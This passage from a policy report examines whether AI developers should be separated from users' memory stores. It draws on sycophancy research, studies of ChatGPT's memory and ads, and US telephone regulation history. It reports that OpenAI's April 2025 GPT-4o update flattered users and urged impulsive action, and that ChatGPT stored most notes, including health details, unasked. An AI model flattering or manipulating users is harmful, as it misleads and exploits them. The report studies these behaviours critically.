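Companies already train models to persuade customers. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that negotiates prices for Fliggy, Alibaba's travel business. Its training rewarded persuasive replies but included checks against false promises and invented facts. In a live test covering 9,653 customer conversations, the agent succeeded at its task 5.94 percentage points more often than an older kind of dialogue system. The two systems differed in many ways, so the test can't show how much of the gain came from the training.

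### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows how user approval can influence a widely used assistant. On 24 April 2025 the company began releasing an update to the model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company trains its models with several rewards, including ones for answers that are correct, helpful and safe, and for answers that users like. The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

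Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model seemed slightly off, but the company's launch process had no specific test for sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users had gone well. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four employees said that users preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought this version was too eager to validate people and keep them talking, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released it.

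By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had also seen cases where a user's memories made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that they did so broadly. The update included changes to memory as well as the new reward, and OpenAI did not publish separate results for each, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from ratings. Still, the episode shows that a developer can release a sycophantic model because users like it, even when its own testers have doubts.

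OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when user trials went well. It also changed its training. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a LessWrong post about GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, quotes OpenAI's description of the new method, in which the company scored replies for sycophancy in conversations representative of real use, then used those scores as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reports significant progress in minimising sycophancy.

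In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model again, after working with more than 170 mental health experts on how it responds to people in distress. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Sensitive Conversations* reports that the update led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards. GPT 5.1 was still sycophantic in the tests by Jain and colleagues.

### Sycophancy without user ratings

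Removing user approval from training would not remove the sycophancy that models learn in other ways. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. One later stage is preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. The models' sycophancy scores before this stage were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

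These models learned from published datasets, while a company can keep collecting new ratings and adjusting its model to get better ones. The study is therefore weak evidence about what happened to GPT-4o, but it is a good reason to doubt that banning user ratings would make assistants fully candid.

A developer that couldn't use its customers' ratings could hire people to rate replies instead. The choice of raters seems to matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied conversations in which a user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on models' replies, people chose the more agreeable reply more often, by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset of ratings from people in five countries, they chose the less agreeable reply more often, by 2.3 points. The datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, so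 the raters may not explain the whole difference.

Language models can grade replies too, but their grading instructions may accidentally reward agreement. For the Meta study, Claude Opus wrote instructions for rewarding values such as "social harmony". Those instructions favoured replies that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user had the facts wrong.

### What a ban on training would change

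A separation law could leave training alone or restrict it in several ways. The table lists the options from least to most strict, starting with moving the memory store.

| Rule | What the developer could still do |
|---|---|
| Another company holds the memory store | Train on ratings and conversations as before |
| The developer also can't train on conversations that contain outside memories | Reward approval in all other conversations |
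| The developer also can't use ratings as a reward | Learn from users' next messages, or from whether they return |
| The developer can't train on users' conversations or reactions at all | Train on simulated users, and choose between finished models by how much people like them |

Banning only ratings would still let developers train models on user approval, because ordinary replies also contain feedback. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that learns from the user's next message, without ratings or a reward model. If our vegetarian answers a recipe with "I don't eat chicken", the model can learn from her correction what it should have written. A message thanking the model for its support could likewise teach it to be more flattering.

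Even under a complete ban on training with users' data, developers could still select for user approval in two ways. They could train models on simulated users, as most of the experiments above did, or they could use approval to choose which model to release. Han and colleagues found that their reward model's scores closely tracked the rate of hearts across ten versions of Meta's chatbot (a correlation of 0.95), although Meta had not trained those versions to win hearts. A developer could test several models on users and release the most popular one. This would influence models less than thousands of rounds of training, but OpenAI launched the April update because user trials were positive.

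A law could therefore regulate which behavior training rewards, as well as which data it uses. For example, it could require developers to show that agreeing with a false claim earns no more reward than correcting it, which is close to the condition Shapira and colleagues identify. Inspectors would need access to the reward models and a good set of test conversations. They would also have to decide which claims are false, which is easier for claims about arithmetic than for claims about a quarrel between friends.

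Barring conversations from training would make models somewhat worse. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* trained models on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and improved their alignment and ability to follow instructions without reducing their other abilities. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* also found real conversations useful, provided that the researchers filtered out the poor ones. Neither paper measures how much worse a leading commercial assistant would become without such data.

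A ban on using approval as a reward would probably have fewer drawbacks than a ban on all training on conversations. In Han and colleagues' experiment, the models trained to win heart reactions from users had lower helpfulness scores than the model that wasn't. Conversations can also help developers correct sycophancy, as OpenAI's method for GPT-5 suggests. A law could allow developers to train on conversations for that purpose while forbidding them to reward approval, but a regulator would have to check what each conversation was used for.

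## What assistants in use show: memory, advertising and switching

Most of the experiments so far used invented profiles or simulated users. There is less evidence from real products, but researchers have examined the notes ChatGPT keeps about real people, and OpenAI has begun to earn money from advertisements, which it can use those notes to help choose.

### What ChatGPT writes down

European data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to a copy of the data that a company holds about them. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, used this right to study ChatGPT's memory. Eighty regular users, recruited through the paid research website Prolific, requested their chat histories and donated them. The files record each time ChatGPT used its note-taking tool, so the researchers could match every note to the message that came before it. They found 2,050 notes, an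 average of about 32 for each of the 65 participants who had any; the other 15 had none.

Only 84 of the notes followed a request to remember something. ChatGPT made the other 96% without being asked. The researchers detected requests by looking for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that". This would miss an instruction like "always give me metric units", so the true share of notes made without a request is probably a little lower. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, ran a similar search that allowed for misspellings and covered English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu. Among 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, ChatGPT made over 95% of the notes without a request.

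Dash and colleagues then had GPT-4o label what the notes contained.

| Content | Share of notes | Share of participants with at least one such note |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data, as the GDPR defines it | 28% | 91% |
| Data that the GDPR protects more strictly, such as health or religion | 7% | 54% |
| Health | About 4% | 35% |

According to OpenAI's documents, ChatGPT should not store sensitive details such as health unless the user asks. Some of these users may have asked, but requests were so rare that ChatGPT must often have stored such details without being asked. The percentages are approximate, because on a sample of 100 notes GPT-4o agreed with human labellers 74% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 88% of the time. The 28% is better understood as the share of notes with an identifying detail in the text itself, since almost any note tied to an account is legally personal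 data.

The researchers also found psychological content in 52% of the notes. One example was a note that a user has "a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". A seller could exploit that fear, but the category extends well beyond weaknesses to desires, intentions, knowledge and beliefs. The researchers counted preferences as desires, so "User prefers vegetarian food" could qualify. The 52% therefore doesn't measure the share of notes that would help someone manipulate a user.

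About 84% of the notes stayed close to what the user had said, so a participant with 32 notes would have about five that went further. Zaman and Hoque report that ChatGPT sometimes turned a passing symptom into a lasting diagnosis. A student who mentioned sleeping badly before an exam might end up with a note that she has insomnia, which ChatGPT could then use in every later answer.

The participants in the smaller study were not typical users. They had at least 100 conversations each, nearly three-quarters were men, and all were willing to give researchers their chats. People with the most private conversations may have declined to take part, which would make the reported shares of sensitive notes too low. Both studies counted notes that ChatGPT wrote during conversations, and OpenAI's newer background system may keep quite different information.

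Dash and colleagues also trained three open models to write the notes that ChatGPT would have written from the same messages. The models' notes scored about 60% on a measure of similarity in meaning to ChatGPT's. Running the models over every message, including those for which ChatGPT had written no notes, would have revealed more sensitive information than ChatGPT's own notes did. This supports the earlier worry about separation, that a developer could rebuild a memory store from the chats it keeps, and a developer would have better tools than these researchers had.

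### What users know about it

*Ghost of the past* (2024) studied 40 users of an assistant with memory. Thirty had not noticed when the assistant added memories, and 36 wanted more control over changes to them.

*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, about ChatGPT's memory. Some thought it lasted only for one conversation, and others thought their chats went straight into the model's training. Even an AI researcher in the group had never used the feature. The interviewees liked not having to repeat themselves, and a few wanted an assistant that felt like someone who knew them. But they also worried about leaks, profiling and unwanted persuasion, so some withheld or disguised personal details.

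These are small groups, and the products have changed since. But this kind of confusion matters because, in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, a platform can profit by exploiting what it knows about users only while they don't realise that it knows. Someone who thinks an assistant forgets each conversation when it ends has no reason to suspect that an offer was timed for a bad week. Confusion is also a problem for plans that put users in charge of an outside memory store, since those plans rely on users to review entries and withdraw permissions.

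### Advertising in ChatGPT

In 2024 Sam Altman called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *OpenAI's New Business Model*, 2026). Less than two years later, OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States, and its advertising business grew quickly.

Within six weeks, the American test was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026). OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the rate at $1 billion on 31 August. The rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by then, so advertising was bringing in less than a dollar a year per user, though many of those users saw no advertisements. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns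 and the programme covered 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

The incentive to influence users depends on how advertisers pay as well as how much they pay. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay per click or have OpenAI's system optimize for an outcome such as a sale. To measure sales, they can install the OpenAI Pixel, code that reports what visitors do on their websites, or send records through the Conversions API. In the earlier worked example, *A* was the revenue from influencing a user who is otherwise a stranger. Payment by results increases *A* wherever the assistant can affect what people buy, whereas a flat fee for showing an advertisement would not.

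These tools also give the developer information that never passes through the memory store. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) adds "custom audiences" to them, which in online advertising usually means groups built from an advertiser's own customer records. If a law moved only the notes and chats away from OpenAI, the company could still learn from a meal-kit seller that the vegetarian user had bought its product.

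EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarises the company's account of how it chooses an advertisement:

1. The advertising system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, then looks for advertisements that are close in meaning.
2. A language model trained for this job reads the conversation and nominates candidates.
3. Filters check each candidate's relevance and eligibility, apply the advertiser's targeting and budget, and remove duplicates.
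4. An auction decides which advertisement wins and what it costs.
5. A last check drops anything unsuitable or too slow. Another model writes a neutral introduction, and the advertisement goes below the reply.

A separate set of services, models and code writes the reply. If the advertising system fails, the answer arrives anyway.

### Whether memories choose the advertisements

Press accounts disagree on whether ChatGPT uses stored information about users to choose advertisements. *ChatGPT começa a exibir anúncios e usa histórico para personalização* (Teixeira, 2026) reported from Brazil in August that it used chat history. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported at the end of that month that it did not use memories, "at least not yet".

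Both were right about some places, because under OpenAI's policy in late October the answer depended on where the user lived and on two settings, one for personalised advertisements and one for past chats and memory.

| User on the Free or Go plan | What can help choose the advertisement |
|---|---|
| In the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) or Switzerland | The current chat, rough location and language |
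| Elsewhere, personalisation off | The current chat, rough location and language |
| Elsewhere, personalisation on, past chats and memory off | The above, plus how the user has responded to earlier advertisements |
| Elsewhere, both on | All of the above, plus past chats and memories |

OpenAI shows no advertisements in Temporary Chats, to accounts it believes belong to children, or next to conversations about health, mental health or politics. Free users can also turn advertisements off if they accept fewer messages and tools.

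ChatGPT advertisements reached 31 European countries on 24 August without personalization, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT ads hit Europe on Monday, but not the personalized kind*. This exception is probably temporary, since OpenAI's European policy already provides for asking users' consent, according to Digiday. With consent, advertisements could draw on past chats, memory, advertising history and data from advertisers.

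Memories may also reach the advertising system through ChatGPT's replies. If our vegetarian lives in Ohio, she can leave ad personalisation on but turn off its use of past chats and memory. OpenAI then promises not to use her memories to choose advertisements, but ChatGPT still uses them to answer her. The policy lists "personalized model responses" in the current chat among the signals that the advertising system may use, so the system could infer her diet from a reply that suggests five vegetarian lunches.

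The difference between regions could help show how much memory adds to commercial influence, which the experiments left open. If European users start consenting to personalised advertisements, OpenAI will be able to compare clicks and purchases before and after consent, or between people who agree and people who don't. The people who agree may already be keener shoppers, so a fairer test would turn memory off for a random share of users who had consented. OpenAI could run that test in a week. A regulator deciding whether to separate memory from AI developers should ask for the result, because a 2% gain in sales would support a very different law from a 50% gain.

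### What other developers do with what they know

Meta makes the widest commercial use of conversations. Since 16 December 2025 it has used conversations with its AI to personalise advertisements and other content. Before the change took effect, 36 organisations complained in a letter, EPIC's *Call for FTC Oversight, Investigation, and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), that users could not opt out and that Meta had told them in a brief email about its privacy policy. According to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI*, Meta says it excludes conversations on certain sensitive subjects, including health, politics and religion. Meta has also begun offering an "Incognito Chat" that stores nothing.

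Meta shows advertisements across its services, so what a person tells its assistant can affect what she sees on Instagram. A law would not prevent this if it kept memory away from the team that builds the assistant but let other parts of the company use the conversations.

Google still promises not to use Gemini chats for advertising, but in January 2026 it said only that it had no "current plans" for advertisements in the Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). By August, Axios listed Google, Meta and OpenAI as companies exploring ways to advertise on their chatbots. Anthropic sells subscriptions and access to its models.

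Apple has gone furthest in limiting what it can learn about its users. Its devices handle the requests they can and send harder ones to servers. Apple says these servers use the data only to answer the request and keep the content hidden from the company. Axios notes that this design means Apple can retain less of a person's history for later personalisation. The protection does not cover requests that the user passes on to ChatGPT.

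OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic each combine a model, an assistant and a memory store, but they use that memory in quite different ways. This fits the economic argument that the temptation to manipulate users comes from how a company earns its money, and that memory strengthens that temptation. The evidence is weak because it comes mostly from the companies' own statements, and any of them could change its policy at any time.

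### A barrier inside one company

OpenAI's information barrier separates advertising from answering, but OpenAI owns both sides and keeps their profits. An outside memory company would instead separate the user's memory record from everything the developer does with it.

OpenAI's barrier targets a serious risk. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, readers chose sponsored books far more often when a chatbot argued for them than when it listed them first but described them neutrally. An advertisement in a labelled box below the reply is much closer to the neutral list. If OpenAI keeps sellers out of the reply itself, it gives up the most effective method in that experiment without having to move anyone's memories.

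The barrier does less to prevent influence that takes longer to appear. People who train the chat model might learn that some kinds of answers bring in more advertising revenue and reward them in post-training. Managers might choose between two finished models partly by how much each one earns. Neither would require the advertising system to send anything to the chat model while it writes a reply. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Awan telling reporters that advertisements "do not influence the core organic model". If that is true and stays true, it would rule out influence through training.

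Outsiders can check whether OpenAI labels its advertisements, whether it keeps them below the reply, and whether they appear in a conversation about depression. A user can select "About this ad" to ask why she received one, but she can't see everything the system read before choosing it, which rewards were used in training, or what targets managers set. A promise not to "optimize for time spent" is especially hard to test. OpenAI could keep that promise as worded and still prefer that people start more conversations, because each one offers another place to put an advertisement.

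In September OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which its *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as business-sponsored agents that people can talk to after clicking an advertisement. People choose to open these conversations, but a barrier around ChatGPT's ordinary answers doesn't protect them while they are talking to a seller's agent. Another risk is what information about them the agent would receive. OpenAI's general rule is that a business sees only the messages people send to it. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that advertisers can now also place bids through two outside firms.

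### Whether advertising has changed the answers

OpenAI's evidence that advertising has not harmed ChatGPT's users is encouraging but slight. In a March update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few people dismissed the advertisements. In August it said that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had stayed strong. It gave no numbers for these measures and did not explain how it calculated them. The measures may also fail to detect steering, because users who have not noticed being steered have no reason to report less trust. In the e-book experiment, people were far more likely to pick a sponsored book when the chatbot hid its intent than when they used an ordinary search page.

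The system's design is better evidence. The chat model still answers when the advertising service is down, so it evidently doesn't need an advertiser's instructions to write its answers, but this isn't evidence about how it was trained.

An auditor could look for an effect from outside by asking ChatGPT the same questions before and after a company starts to advertise. Suppose ChatGPT recommends a certain meal kit in 10% of its answers about quick dinners, and the advertising contract raises this to 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs this many answers from each period:

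*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88)/0.02² ≈ 3,800

That is affordable for a university or a consumer group. The auditor would also need to follow similar companies that didn't advertise, since a new OpenAI model or a rise in the meal kit's popularity could also change the results between the two periods. Comparing accounts with and without advertisements would be easier, but it would miss the most worrying case, in which training has made the model favour advertisers. Every account using that model would then get biased answers, including accounts that pay to avoid advertisements.

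Even a thorough audit of which brands an assistant mentions would miss a general bias toward buying. The assistant might suggest purchases slightly more often, whichever company sells the product, or talk people out of repairing what they own. This would benefit advertisers as a group without making any single brand stand out.

The clearest case involving engagement rather than advertising is the flattering GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released well before ChatGPT carried advertisements. A company could also use memory to keep people talking. EPIC's letter cites an analyst's view that Meta's chatbot could "dramatically boost engagement" by starting conversations based on what people had said before. That was a forecast, so it doesn't show that such messages work.

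Advertising might also reward developers for learning more about people. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, told Axios that a system that knows more about someone can more easily make "escalating requests for private details" that feel natural. The five-day experiment by Akbulut and colleagues gives this tentative support, since the rate at which people revealed personal details grew faster when their chatbot remembered earlier conversations. OpenAI is also collecting more than chats through Computer History, an optional feature announced in August that lets ChatGPT keep a record of the apps and websites a person uses.

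### Moving to another assistant

Leaving has become easier for users who dislike any of this. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reported in October that most major chatbots let people download their conversations. Google and Meta accept files of chats from other services, while Claude takes a summary of memories, so what a person keeps depends on the method.

| Method | What reaches the new assistant | What she loses or has to redo |
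|---|---|---|
| Importing a file of chats (Google, Meta) | What she and the old assistant said, private matters included | The old assistant's profile of her, which the new one must work out again |
| Importing a summary of memories (Claude) | The old assistant's description of her | The conversations behind it, and anything the summary left out |
| Importing a file that she has edited first | The conversations she chose to keep | Whatever she removed, even if it would have been useful |

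The open models that imitated ChatGPT's notes suggest that a new assistant could recover a rough likeness of a user's old profile from a file of her chats, but not the same profile. A summary written by the old assistant avoids this work but depends on the company she is leaving, whose assistant decides what to mention. Neither method is likely to carry over what the advertising system has learned. OpenAI keeps a user's responses to advertisements out of ChatGPT's memory, which is good for the answers she gets but also means that a memory summary won't include those responses.

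The third row describes Selective Memory, a free tool from CDT. It reads a file of ChatGPT or Claude chats on the user's computer and uses keywords and simple patterns to flag conversations that may be sensitive, such as those that mention health, money or a location. The user decides which to keep and what to black out, and the tool writes a clean file for the new service. Without such a step, the user has to bring all of the chats or none, and whatever they bring comes under the new company's terms, including its rules on training.

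CDT calls the tool a demonstration meant to prompt AI companies to act. Users currently have to install the programming language Python and go through their conversations one at a time, which few people with several hundred chats will do. A keyword filter can easily find "diabetes", but it will miss other sensitive information. For example, a string of messages sent at three in the morning might reveal more about someone's state of mind without using a flagged word. The file itself can also endanger some people. Tech and Social Cohesion, which approaches the subject from peacebuilding work, points out that a readable record of everything someone has told an AI could put them at risk if soldiers searched their phone at a checkpoint.

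It is unclear whether any of this has led people to leave. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* describes what the import tools do but gives no figures for how many people have used them. A count of imports would not show how many people left, because someone can copy her chats into Gemini and keep using ChatGPT. It would be better to track people who import their records and see how many stop using the old assistant within, say, three months, compared with similar people who had no import tool. To learn whether portability restrains manipulation, researchers would also have to ask people why they left. If most left for a cheaper plan or a better model, the chance that manipulation drives a user away (*q* in the worked example) may have hardly changed.

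## United States telephone companies: services and customer data kept apart

American regulators have long decided which businesses a telephone company may combine. In 1980 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) told AT&T, the dominant telephone company, to sell computer services through a separate subsidiary. An antitrust settlement broke up AT&T in 1984. In 1996 Congress instead left telephone companies whole but limited what they could do with records of their customers' calls.

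### A separate company for computer services

By the 1960s, businesses such as IBM were delivering data processing over telephone lines, and telephone companies wanted to sell it too. *People of the State of California v. Federal Communications Commission* (1990), a federal appeals ruling from the Ninth Circuit, describes the FCC's concerns. A telephone company could give rival data services worse connections than its own. It could also shift the costs of its data business onto ordinary callers, who had no other local telephone company. Regulators based telephone rates on costs, so if a company booked a data programmer's salary as a telephone expense, callers would pay it.

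The FCC's 1980 rules, known as Computer II, let AT&T offer "enhanced" services, which combine communications with data processing, only through a company with its own facilities, staff and accounts. That company had to obtain telephone lines on the same terms as outside competitors. This was legal separation, since AT&T still owned the company and kept its profits.

The FCC later applied the same rule to the local companies that AT&T gave up in the break-up. The companies argued that they no longer needed it. The FCC replied that if the same staff sold both telephone lines and data services, dividing the costs fairly would be difficult and sometimes impossible. Between 1982 and 1985, appeals courts upheld the separation orders, according to a later ruling, *Illinois Bell Telephone Company v. Federal Communications Commission*.

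In its 1986 Computer III decision, the FCC reversed its position and concluded that separate subsidiaries duplicated staff and facilities, discouraged new services and cost more than they were worth. It let the local companies combine the two businesses if they followed rules on accounting and network access.

The Ninth Circuit threw out this decision in 1990. It accepted that combining the businesses might benefit customers and that new technical rules might stop the companies from giving rivals poor connections. But it found no good support for the FCC's claim that the danger of cost-shifting had fallen. The FCC responded with stricter accounting rules, more audits and a cap on telephone prices. In *The People of the State of California v. Federal Communications Commission* (1994), the court accepted these measures against cost-shifting but sent the decision back because the FCC had retreated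 from the fully open network that it had once made a condition of ending separation. The companies sold combined services throughout under FCC waivers.

The price cap is the most useful part of this history for AI assistants. Accounting rules are meant to detect when a company moves costs, while a cap leaves it little to gain by moving them, because higher costs no longer raise the price it may charge. A limit on what a developer earns by steering its users would similarly lower *A* in the worked example, whoever held the memory store.

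Cannon (2003), in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries*, concludes that the FCC's decisions on computer services contributed to the internet's success. The separate subsidiaries can explain only part of this large benefit, because the FCC had also chosen not to regulate data services the way it regulated telephone calls, and it kept that policy after it stopped requiring the subsidiaries.

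### What the wait for voice mail cost

The best-documented drawback of Computer II is that it delayed voice messaging, which lets a telephone company take messages for a customer who is out or already on the line. In 1981, AT&T asked to run this service as part of its ordinary telephone network. It said that a separated version would take three years to redesign and cost much more. The FCC gave the extra cost little weight and refused, because a separated version was technically possible. The settlement that broke up AT&T then banned its former local companies from offering such services. A court lifted that ban in 1988, and the companies introduced voice messaging in 1990.

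*Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (Hausman, 1997) estimates that the FCC and the courts delayed the service by five to seven years. To value the service, Hausman used data on subscriptions and prices in 18 states from 1991 to 1994, and found that a 1% price rise reduced subscriptions by about 1.6%. He then estimated how much more people would have been willing to pay.

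His most cautious version treats demand as a straight line. The average price was about $8 a month, and at about $13 nobody would have subscribed. The keenest customers therefore gained $5 a month, the least keen gained almost nothing, and the average gain was $2.50. With 16 million subscribers, the total is

16 million × $2.50 × 12 = $480 million a year

Hausman prefers a curved demand line, on which some people would pay far more than $13. This gives an estimate of $1.27 billion a year, and his other estimates range up to $2.1 billion. The preferred estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of $610 million. To apply it to the lost years, he had to assume that people would have adopted voice messaging as widely in 1988 as in 1994. Assuming a price 50% higher in 1988, he estimates that year's loss at about $1.1 billion.

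Two economists commented on Hausman's estimate when he published it. Ariel Pakes distrusted the statistical model, partly because it didn't include the price of answering machines, the obvious alternative to voice mail. But he found the cautious version convincing, and thought a loss of $1 billion a year was, if anything, too low. Gregory Rosston, then the FCC's deputy chief economist, objected to blaming the FCC for the whole delay. He suggested that withholding permission might have pushed the telephone companies to open their networks to competitors, which could have been worth more than voice mail. Hausman replied that it was consumers who lost out from this kind of bargaining.

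They also disagreed about what separation had protected people from. Hausman put the potential loss from cost-shifting at less than $100,000, because very few people give up their telephone when the price rises a little. Rosston pointed out that higher bills could still move a lot of money from customers to companies. Both can be right, because Hausman counted only the loss to the economy as a whole. When a customer overpays by $20, the company gains that $20, so the overpayment itself doesn't add to the loss he counted.

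The loss from separation also depended on whether another company would offer the service. The FCC expected competitors to sell voice messaging to homes and small businesses, but according to Hausman they never did. MCI, a rival telephone company, told the Ninth Circuit that the local companies' behavior could keep competitors out of such markets. If so, some of the loss came from the monopoly that separation was supposed to restrain.

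Voice messaging suffered so badly because AT&T had designed it to run inside its telephone exchanges. Similarly, some AI memory features would be much easier to separate than others. Another company's database can easily supply the fact that a user is vegetarian, but a system in which the model learns to manage its own memories might need redesigning. A law could allow waivers for such systems. The regulator deciding on them should weigh what users would lose by waiting, whereas in 1981 the FCC asked little more than whether separation was possible.

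### The break-up of 1984

Before the break-up, AT&T's Bell System provided more than 85% of local telephone service, about 85% of long-distance service and 82% of telephone equipment. Competitors complained that it used its local lines to shut them out of the other two markets. The Justice Department sued in 1974, and AT&T settled in January 1982 by agreeing to give up its 22 local companies, which became seven independent regional groups known as the "Baby Bells". AT&T kept its long-distance business, its equipment maker, Western Electric, and its research arm, Bell Laboratories. The Baby Bells had to give every long-distance company equal access to their lines, and they could not sell long-distance service or make equipment.

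*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) reports that Western Electric supplied 92% of the Bell System's telecommunications equipment in 1982 and 58% in 1986. Before the break-up, Western Electric was already a legally separate subsidiary, but the local telephone companies still bought almost everything from their sister company. They started to shop around once they and Western Electric had different owners. This is good evidence that people in a corporate group take the group's profits into account. It suggests that a memory subsidiary owned by a developer's parent company would tend to favour that developer, whatever the subsidiary's directors intended.

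Other companies took the opportunity to sell to the new customers. The number of American firms making telephone and telegraph equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

To study how the break-up affected innovation, Watzinger and Schnitzer compared patents in technologies where Bell had been active before the lawsuit with patents in similar technologies where it hadn't. Patenting in the two groups followed similar trends during the 1970s but diverged after AT&T agreed to the settlement. For Bell's own patents, the researchers built an artificial comparison company from the records of IBM, Kodak and General Electric. They used a slightly different mix of companies for Bell's most-cited patents.

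| Patents by American inventors, 1982 to 1990 | Estimated effect of the break-up |
|---|---|
| All patents in technologies where Bell had been active | +19% (interval 7% to 31%) |
| The same, leaving out software and data patents | +16% |
| Patents by Bell's successor companies | −24% |
| Patents by those companies that were among the most cited in their fields | +37% |

The growth came from other companies, with nearly two-thirds of it from firms that had patented before. Patents also spread across more kinds of technology, so these companies were not simply copying Bell.

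At about the same time, software became easier to patent (1981), Computer II changed the rules for data services, and a new patent appeals court opened (1982). Leaving out software and data patents makes only a small difference, as the table shows. Research spending also rose relative to sales at telecommunications companies outside the Bell System, so companies weren't just filing more patents on the same amount of work. Another effect of Computer II is harder to rule out. It overrode state rules on the sale of telephones and other equipment used in customers' homes and offices, which may have encouraged inventors of equipment unrelated to data. The 19% is therefore better evidence for opening up the industry as a whole than for the change of ownership alone.

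The effect on prices is even harder to isolate. Long-distance calls became much cheaper after 1984, but regulators were also moving part of the cost of local lines from long-distance rates to a fixed monthly charge, so some customers were paying the same costs on a different part of the bill. The break-up did little for local prices because each Baby Bell inherited a regional monopoly. The Ninth Circuit quoted another appeals court's view that the industry's worst bottlenecks are local.

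Most local competition came after a 1996 law required the local companies to open their networks. *Quantifying the benefits of entry into local phone service* (Economides, Seim and Viard, 2008) studied households in New York State between 1999 and 2003. The average customer of a new local company gained the equivalent of $2.33 a month from competition, or 6.2% of her bill. A separate memory company could easily resemble a Baby Bell, keeping the same hold over its users under a new owner, unless the law also let people take their records elsewhere.

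The 1996 law also let the Baby Bells sell long-distance service in their own regions once they met a 14-point checklist on opening their local networks. Many of the separated companies then merged. Southwestern Bell bought three of the other six regional companies and, in 2005, AT&T, whose name it took. Two more Baby Bells merged and became part of Verizon, which bought MCI. By the end of 2006, two companies owned six of the original seven and sold both local and long-distance service. The equipment business stayed separate because AT&T had spun it off in 1996 as Lucent. Lawmakers who separated memory from developers would need to specify whether the two could merge again later, and on what conditions.

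### Rules on calling records

A telephone company knows whom its customers call, when, for how long and from where. Section 222 of the Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996, calls this "customer proprietary network information". A company may use it to provide and bill for the service it came from, but needs the customer's approval for most other purposes. For example, if a woman phones Lisbon every Sunday, her telephone company can use that information to bill her for the calls, but has to ask her before passing it to a travel agent.

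Companies and the FCC soon disagreed about what counts as approval. In 1998 the FCC required companies to get customers' opt-in consent before using their records to market a different kind of service. US West, one of the Baby Bells, argued that this restricted its freedom of speech. A federal appeals court agreed in 1999, saying the FCC had not shown why an opt-out rule would be inadequate. In 2002 the FCC adopted an opt-out rule for much of a company's marketing of its own communications services, but kept the opt-in rule for most disclosures to outsiders. It tightened the rules in 2007, after data brokers had obtained call records by impersonating customers. Companies then needed opt-in consent to share records with marketing partners, a requirement that another appeals court upheld in 2009.

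An American law on assistants' memories could face similar lawsuits, and the result would matter because many people never change a default setting. An opt-out rule would therefore let a developer use most people's memories for marketing. An opt-in rule would protect these people, although a developer could keep asking them until they agreed.

Rules about how companies use customer data don't prevent theft. In 2015 AT&T agreed to pay $25 million after workers at foreign call centres took customers' personal details and passed them to outsiders. In 2024 it disclosed that thieves had copied records of calls and texts for nearly all its mobile customers, covering about six months of 2022. AT&T had stored those records with an outside cloud company, but storing data elsewhere doesn't protect it if access to it is poorly secured.

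### The location-data fines

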